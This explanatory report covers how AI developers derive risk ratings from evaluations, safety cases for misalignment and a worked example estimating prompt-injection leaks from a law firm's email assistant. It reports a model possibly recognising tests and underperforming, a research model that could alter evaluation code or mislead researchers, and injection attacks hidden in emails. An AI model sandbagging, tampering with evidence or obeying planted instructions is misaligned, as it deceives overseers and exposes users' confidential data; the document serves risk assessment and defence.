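| Rule-out | The model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, so it isn't dangerous | Sonnet 5 and automated AI research | The test becomes too easy, or the model hides its ability |
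| Precaution | The developer can't exclude the capability, so it acts as if the model has it | Astra in August | Every model eventually qualifies if the tests are poor |
| Override | One severe finding counts for more than many good results | Misalignment risk after the summer's incidents | A flawed or unusual finding sets the rating |
| Rating after safeguards | The capability is dangerous, but protections reduce the risk | The release of Astra | Someone gets round the protections |

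Rule-out tests are informative mainly when a model fails. Suppose 99% of models with a dangerous capability would pass an easy test, as would half of those without it. A failure then cuts the odds that a model has the capability fiftyfold (a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.5), while a pass roughly doubles them. A developer that has relied on such tests therefore loses most of its evidence once its models start passing. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic could no longer use this method for one of its AI research thresholds in February 2026, and went ahead based partly on a survey of its own employees. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* found the autonomy tests fully saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further progress.

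Developers can compare a model with a stronger one instead of using the easy test. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument works only if the stronger model's rating is sound, and developers can't use it to rate the strongest model.

Under a precautionary rule, a developer applies stricter controls unless the evidence shows they are unnecessary. If leaving a Critical model without special controls would be 100 times as bad as applying them needlessly, even a 1% chance that the model is Critical justifies them. OpenAI planned and ran evaluations in advance as though each new model could reach High. The rule also has drawbacks for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards could slow or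 stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers don't always follow a strict precautionary rule, under which an inconclusive result counts as reaching a risk threshold until a better test rules it out. In a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but under the strict rule the result would still have counted as reaching the threshold.

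A rating of the risk that remains after safeguards is not directly comparable to a capability rating. Anthropic (2026) rated the catastrophic risks of deploying Opus 4.8 as low "given our current mitigations", whereas Astra's Critical rating describes an ability measured before safeguards.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning in full: the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the arguments for that claim, and the evidence behind each argument. Critics can then challenge each argument separately. They can accept every test result but reject the case because, for example, the tests didn't cover the system as customers use it.

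Among these documents, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closest to this form. Its misalignment rating depends on eight claims.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
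| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the threats well enough |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low |

Four arguments support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each suggest that hidden misalignment of this kind is unlikely. Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and its review of how it trained these models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic combines these moderate conclusions into "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the arguments are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But if there were a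 10% chance that a single flaw made all four worthless, the odds would fall only by a factor of nine.

Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, could be such a flaw because it would affect both the alignment tests and the company's experience with earlier models. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The review may catch errors, but it isn't independent evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

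Anthropic updates the case by describing changes since the last version. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities and that support for claims 3 and 4 was weaker, but still considered the conclusions sound because they had more support than they needed. The overall rating stayed low. thezvi mostly agrees, but worries that a developer can dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. A developer could guard against this by rebuilding the whole case at fixed intervals, even when no single model seems to require it.

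In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training. A developer can't test a finished model before training it, so the safety case would have to rely on containment, monitoring, security and tests of earlier versions. OpenAI had just faced a similar problem when it held back its largest planned training run while it set higher standards for the training environment. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

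A model that helps with AI research could tamper with the evidence used in a safety case. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes how such a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. If reviewers missed such changes, the next model's safety case could rest on false evidence. Developers who let models help with evaluations therefore need some results that the models could not have changed.

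### What outside reviewers confirmed and disputed

Outside testers examined both companies' models, but often answered narrower questions than those the ratings depend on. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company developed Opus 5.5. Anthropic said outside findings were consistent with its rating for AI research.

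That agreement doesn't extend to the CB-2 or misalignment ratings. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR was not paid for its work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. A summary produced this way gives readers more assurance than a company's own account, but less than a review the company can't edit.

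AISI, METR and the testing group Frontier Design examined Mythos 5.2 before release, Help Net Security reports. thezvi, who saw only published material, accepted that the model was below CB-2 and tentatively accepted the low misalignment rating, but disputed the rating for AI research. One test for the AI research threshold is whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, and Anthropic said it hadn't. thezvi pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher.

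The best single estimate is below the threshold, so Anthropic's conclusion is defensible if the policy is based on what is most likely. If Anthropic has to rule out a doubling, 32 results in 100 are far too many. The policy also applies when Anthropic expects such a doubling but hasn't observed one. According to thezvi, the day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it stated in an updated filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic relied on different parts of the same rule in the filing and the system card.

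Outside testers also disagreed with one another about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. It was the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI released outside the company. The results below are from thezvi's account of the card.

| Tester | Area | Change since GPT-6 Astra, or overall finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology | Little overall progress, with some scores lower |
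| Sequitur Research | Biology | Large improvements |
| SecureBio | Biology | Some improvements and some declines |
| Two experts | Biology | Weak overall at coming up with threats |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Among the strongest models |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | No improvement |

The cybersecurity rating is already Critical, the top level, so the disagreement there couldn't raise it. The disagreement in biology matters more because the next level up is Critical, and OpenAI has begun preparing for a model to reach it. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and performed below its ability. That would explain some low scores, but so would differences between the tests. OpenAI could learn more by giving Sequitur's tasks to its own graders than by averaging the six findings.

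### Whether numbers would be more honest

thezvi describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes", while adding that most of the resulting decisions are good. The harsher version of this charge is that nobody can prove such ratings wrong. A developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, decides which weaknesses are disqualifying and can reword the threshold later. It also earns money from releasing the model. For both the biological and the cyber ratings of Mythos 5.2, thezvi asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and finds no clear answer.

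Events can still prove an argued rating wrong, although it is better to find the error in testing. Anthropic abandoned its "very low" rating after its models broke into real organisations. Developers also publish ratings that look bad for them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and called it Critical, and later admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement. These admissions are evidence against simple dishonesty, but they would be stronger evidence if a bad rating had kept a product off the market. OpenAI released both models.

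Developers can reply that a probability would depend on the same judgements but make them harder to see. To give the probability that Opus 5.5 has reached CB-2, Anthropic would have to decide how to weigh a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 against 8.4 working days saved. Two honest teams could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and readers might trust "4%" more than a paragraph that admits uncertainty. With a written argument, readers can at least see which weaknesses the company considered decisive.

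That reply is right about where the judgements come from, but the dispute over AI research shows that a numerical threshold makes a conclusion easier to challenge. The threshold was a doubling, so thezvi could point to the estimate of 1.88 and its range and say exactly why the conclusion didn't follow. CB-2 doesn't state what score, success rate or time saved would count as "functionally substitute", so no one can make a comparable objection there.

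A developer can keep the argument but make it testable by naming, before the tests begin, the results that would change the rating. For example, Anthropic could state that it will treat CB-2 as reached if two expert teams produce plans that independent graders score at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The choice of 6 would be a judgement, but critics who thought it too high could say so before Anthropic knew the results. They could also see if Anthropic later raised the threshold to 8. The EU Code already has a similar requirement that signatories list conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold.

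## A worked example from test results to a risk level

A company that buys an AI system can also fix its rating scale before it sees any results. The following case and all its numbers are imaginary. A law firm wants to give its staff an email assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the firm's files and sends replies. The firm worries that the assistant will send a confidential file to an outsider who shouldn't have it. It decides that fewer than one such leak a year is low risk, one to ten is moderate and more than ten is high. It then collects four results.

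| Source | Cause of a leak | One trial | Leaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Known attack techniques | One prepared email | 0 of 600 | 0% |
| Red team | A new attack technique | One whole campaign | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Scenario tests | Confused instructions, no attacker | One request from an employee | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| A year's logs from a comparable product | Known attack techniques | One real attack | 2 of 380 | 0.5% |

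A different tester ran each red-team campaign, without knowing what the others had found. In a typical scenario test, an employee asks the assistant to send a draft to Maria, but the address book contains two Marias, one of whom works for the opposing side. The logs come from another law firm of about the same size and contain no attack that used the new technique.

### Three wrong answers

Suppose the firm expects 400 attacks next year, 380 with known techniques and 20 with the new one. The red team's 15% success rate applies only to the new technique. If known techniques worked that often, 57 of the 380 logged attacks would have succeeded, but only two did. An assessor who applies the 15% to all 400 expected attacks therefore overestimates the risk, getting 60 leaks and a high rating.

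The assessor must also check what counts as one attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against AI agents. Across 13 models, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded. The law firm's 15%, by contrast, is a rate per campaign. One campaign may include dozens of attempts, so multiplying 15% by the number of hostile emails would greatly overstate the number of leaks.

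A second assessor sees no failures in 600 benchmark attacks, so expects no leaks and rates the risk low. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which would mean about two leaks in 380 attacks. The benchmark also includes no attacks that use the new technique and no confused employees.

A third assessor wrongly averages the three test rates, 0%, 15% and 4%, and gets 6.3%. Applied to 400 attacks, this gives 25 leaks and a high rating. The average is meaningless because it mixes a rate per email, a rate per campaign and a rate per request, and running more tests wouldn't fix that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens mismatched attack success rates to a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another.

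### Adding up the leaks

The firm should instead multiply each rate by how often its own conditions arise, and then add the results.

| Cause of a leak | Exposure in a year | Rate | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | 380 attacks, from the logs | 2 in 380 | 2 |
| New technique | 20 skilled attacks, assumed | 15% | 3 |
| Confused instructions | 10 situations, assumed | 4% | 0.4 |
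| Total | | | 5.4 |

The total of 5.4 leaks a year falls in the moderate band. A "skilled attack" here means a real attack that uses the new technique and is about as persistent as one red-team campaign.

This sum is correct even if the three causes are related, as long as the firm counts each loss only once. Srivastava (2026) makes this point about expected losses in *R-BED*, which proposes a method for getting from test results to a deployment decision. If an attacker's email confuses an employee who then gives the assistant a bad instruction, the firm should count the leak under one cause only.

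For known techniques, the firm uses the logs because they record attacks that real outsiders chose to make. The benchmark and the logs don't seriously conflict. If their true failure rates were the same, both failures would fall among the 380 real attacks about 15% of the time by chance. Pooling the two sources gives two failures in 980 attacks, or 0.8 leaks a year instead of the 2 estimated from the logs alone. The firm keeps the higher figure because the benchmark's attacks may be easier to resist than real ones.

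The clean benchmark is still useful. Two successes in 380 attacks are, on their own, compatible with 0.2 to 7.2 leaks a year, and 7.2 would push the total above ten. Including the benchmark lowers the upper limit to about 2.8, which keeps the total moderate.

However, the logs describe another firm's exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that event counts aren't risk estimates until someone defines the opportunities for those events. If the law firm receives twice as much outside email as the other firm, it should expect about 760 known attacks and four resulting leaks, which would raise the total to 7.4.

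Leaks from confused instructions contribute least to the total, but published tests suggest that the firm should check its 4% failure rate. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks with no attacker, models shared information they should have withheld in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. If the firm's assistant failed 50.9% of the time, ten confused situations would cause about five leaks, and the total would be 10.1. That rate probably doesn't apply here, because the benchmark normally put four sensitive items into each case, it counted other disclosures besides files sent to outsiders, and the worst model, Grok-3, is old.

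The failure rate also depends heavily on the system. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives examples of three agents leaking information and of Claude Opus 4.7 completing two of the same tasks without a leak. The firm was therefore right to test its own assistant.

It should also check which files its 200 scenarios contained. According to *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents protect obvious identifiers such as credit card numbers far better than information that is sensitive only in context. An assistant might withhold a file marked "confidential" but send an unmarked draft of a settlement offer. If all 200 scenarios used marked files, the 4% is probably too low.

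The firm could count the confused situations, instead of assuming ten a year, by replaying a few months of its own email, much as Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, their method estimated real failure rates better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. The firm can put off this count, though, because at a 4% failure rate it would need 125 confused situations a year, more than twelve times its assumption, before the total reached ten.

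### How many skilled attacks would make the risk high

The figure of 20 skilled attacks is a guess by the firm's security adviser, and those attacks account for more than half of the expected leaks. The firm should therefore work out how many skilled attacks would change the rating. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls such a number a switching value. It requires at least a sensitivity analysis, which varies the main assumptions, and switching values for the option officials prefer.

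To find the switching value, the firm writes the total as a formula, sets it equal to the threshold and solves for the unknown:

2 + 0.4 + 0.15 × skilled attacks = 10, so skilled attacks = 50.7

The rating becomes high at about 51 skilled attacks a year. It can't become low even with no skilled attacks, because the other two causes already produce 2.4 leaks.

The adviser might argue that 51 is implausible because the other firm's logs show no attacks of this kind. The strength of that argument depends on what share of such attacks the logs would detect. With none recorded in a year, the 95% upper bound on the number of attacks is about three divided by the detection rate. If the logs would detect every skilled attack, the bound is 3 a year and the total is 2.85. At 10% detection the bound is 30 and the total is 6.9, and at 5% the bound is 60 and the total is 11.4. The rating changes from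 moderate to high when detection falls below about 6%.

By guessing 20, the adviser therefore implicitly assumes that the other firm misses most skilled attacks. If the logs detected half of them, 20 attacks would almost certainly have left at least one record. The bound equals 20 only when the logs detect about 15% of skilled attacks.

In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the assistant's final reply also hid what had happened. In one, a marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user saw an ordinary summary. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have rerun the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, so the original success rates describe older models. But a user who sees only the final reply still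 has no reason to report such an attack.

Criminals are already using hidden instructions too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the law firm can conclude that such attacks occur but can't work out a yearly number of attacks from the report.

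### How far the 15% could be wrong

Three successes in 20 campaigns are too few to establish that the success rate is exactly 15%. A common shortcut for the 95% range takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. Here that gives −0.6% to 30.6%, but a success rate can't be negative. NIST's *Confidence intervals* warns that such symmetrical limits may be inaccurate when there are few failures or trials, and explains an exact method.

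The exact lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes in 20 campaigns would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 3.2% and 37.9%, the same range Srivastava gives for three successful attacks in 20 tests of an imaginary refund agent. The table shows the total leaks for each combination of detection and success rate.

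| Share of skilled attacks detected | Skilled attacks a year (upper bound) | Total at 3.2% success | Total at 15% | Total at 37.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.85 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 20 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.98 |
| 10% | 30 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 5% | 60 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

With 20 skilled attacks, the rating stays moderate across the whole range, though only just. With 30, it becomes high near the top.

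The range also assumes that the campaigns were independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes a similar assumption about repeated answers from one model, and cautions that its uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the answers are not independent.

### Measuring detection next

The next table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

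| Quantity | Range | Total leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with confused instructions | 1.7% to 7.7% | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Leaks from known techniques, using the logs and the benchmark | 0.1 to 2.8 | 3.5 to 6.2 |
| Success rate of the new technique | 3.2% to 37.9% | 3.0 to 9.98 |
| Number of skilled attacks, at 100% to 5% detection | 3 to 60 | 2.85 to 11.4 |

Only the number of skilled attacks changes the rating on its own, and its range has no natural upper limit. At a 1% detection rate, the logs would be consistent with 300 skilled attacks and 47 leaks a year. The firm should therefore measure its detection rate next.

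More red teaming would help less. If the firm paid for another 20 campaigns and three more succeeded, the range for the success rate would narrow to 5.7% to 29.8%. With 60 skilled attacks a year, the total could still be from 5.8 to 20.3.

To measure detection, the law firm could ask the other firm to let testers send its assistant 20 harmless attacks that use the new technique. The testers should vary the wording and not warn the security staff, who would otherwise look harder than usual. They would then count how many attacks appear in the logs. The drill has to take place at the other firm because the law firm is relying on that firm's empty log. It also has to use last year's logging settings, or the result won't apply to last year's record.

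If the logs catch at least seven of the 20, the exact 95% range for detection starts at 15.4%. The rating would then stay moderate even if the new technique worked 37.9% of the time. If the logs catch none, detection is probably below 14%, and the firm can't rule out a high risk. Even a perfect score in a short drill would leave some doubt. Srivastava's refund agent passes all ten monitoring drills, but the lower limit on its success rate is only 69%.

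The firm could also make the rating less dependent on detection by adding a safeguard. Srivastava's refund agent has a separate check that blocks payments above a limit, regardless of the model's output. In 60 forced attempts, no such payment goes through, which gives an exact upper limit of 6% on the check's failure rate. If the law firm had an equally reliable check on outgoing files that worked against all three causes, expected leaks would fall from 5.4 to about 0.3 and the rating would be low. Even the worst total in the earlier table, 25.1, would fall to 1.5. The firm would first have to test the check on disguised files, as with the office assistant's mail filter.

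### The rating statement

The partners who approve the assistant won't read all these calculations, so the firm needs a one-page statement. *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), is a good model. EFSA tells assessors to give a clear overall result for the uncertainties they have quantified and to describe those they haven't. For each of the latter, they should explain its cause, what they assumed about it and what could reduce it. They must not use words that imply how large or likely it is, so the firm shouldn't call an untested technique a "minor" concern. Assessors should also state exactly what a probability refers to and always give the numerical range.

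| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System and harm | The email assistant, in the version and with the settings that the firm tested, sends a confidential file to an outsider who shouldn't have it. The rating covers the first 12 months of use. |
| Level | Moderate (one to ten leaks a year), provisional until the firm has measured detection. |
| Estimate and range | 5.4 leaks a year, with a range of 2.5 to 25. The range allows for 3 to 60 skilled attacks a year and a success rate of 3.2% to 37.9%. It holds the other two causes at 2.4 leaks and assumes that the comparable product's logs detect at least 5% of skilled attacks. |
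| Deciding evidence | The new technique succeeded in 3 of 20 red-team campaigns. Known techniques succeeded in 2 of 380 real attacks on a comparable product. The assistant's clean benchmark supports a low rate for known techniques only. |
| Assumptions | The firm will face 20 skilled attacks and 10 confused situations a year. It receives about as many known attacks as the other firm, whose logs record every successful one. |
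| Not quantified | Attackers may use techniques that nobody has tested. The estimate includes no leaks from them. New red-team campaigns could find some of these techniques. |
| What would raise the level | Evidence of more than 50 skilled attacks a year, detection below 6%, or five recorded leaks within three months. |
| What would lower the level | A tested check on outgoing files that brings the expected total below one leak a year. |
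| Expiry | Six months after approval, or sooner if the model, its tools or its permissions change. |

The trigger of five leaks in three months is based on the estimate of 5.4 leaks a year. If leaks occur independently at that average rate, a three-month period will contain five or more only about 1% of the time. If the firm does see five, it should suspect that its estimate is too low and reopen the assessment.

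Under Srivastava's stricter rules, a developer can claim that a failure rate is below a threshold only if the upper limit of the range is at or below it. By that standard, the claim that the assistant will leak no more than ten files a year is "unresolved", which he says must never be treated as safe. No one has tested whether his method leads to better decisions, but this rule suits a firm for which one leaked file could ruin a case. The partners could follow it by limiting the assistant to internal email until the drill is complete.

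### Errors a reviewer can spot

A reviewer doesn't need to repeat the tests to find most of the mistakes in a rating like this one. The reviewer should send the report back if the assessor has:

- applied one success rate to every attack, whatever the technique
- treated a test with no failures as proof of a zero failure rate
- averaged rates per email, per campaign and per request
- counted incidents without saying how many attacks, users or emails produced them
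- cited an empty log without estimating what share of attacks it would detect
- listed guesses beside measurements without marking which are which
- given a range for a small sample that falls below zero
- used results from a different version of the system, or from one with different safeguards
- left out how far the main assumption can move before the level changes
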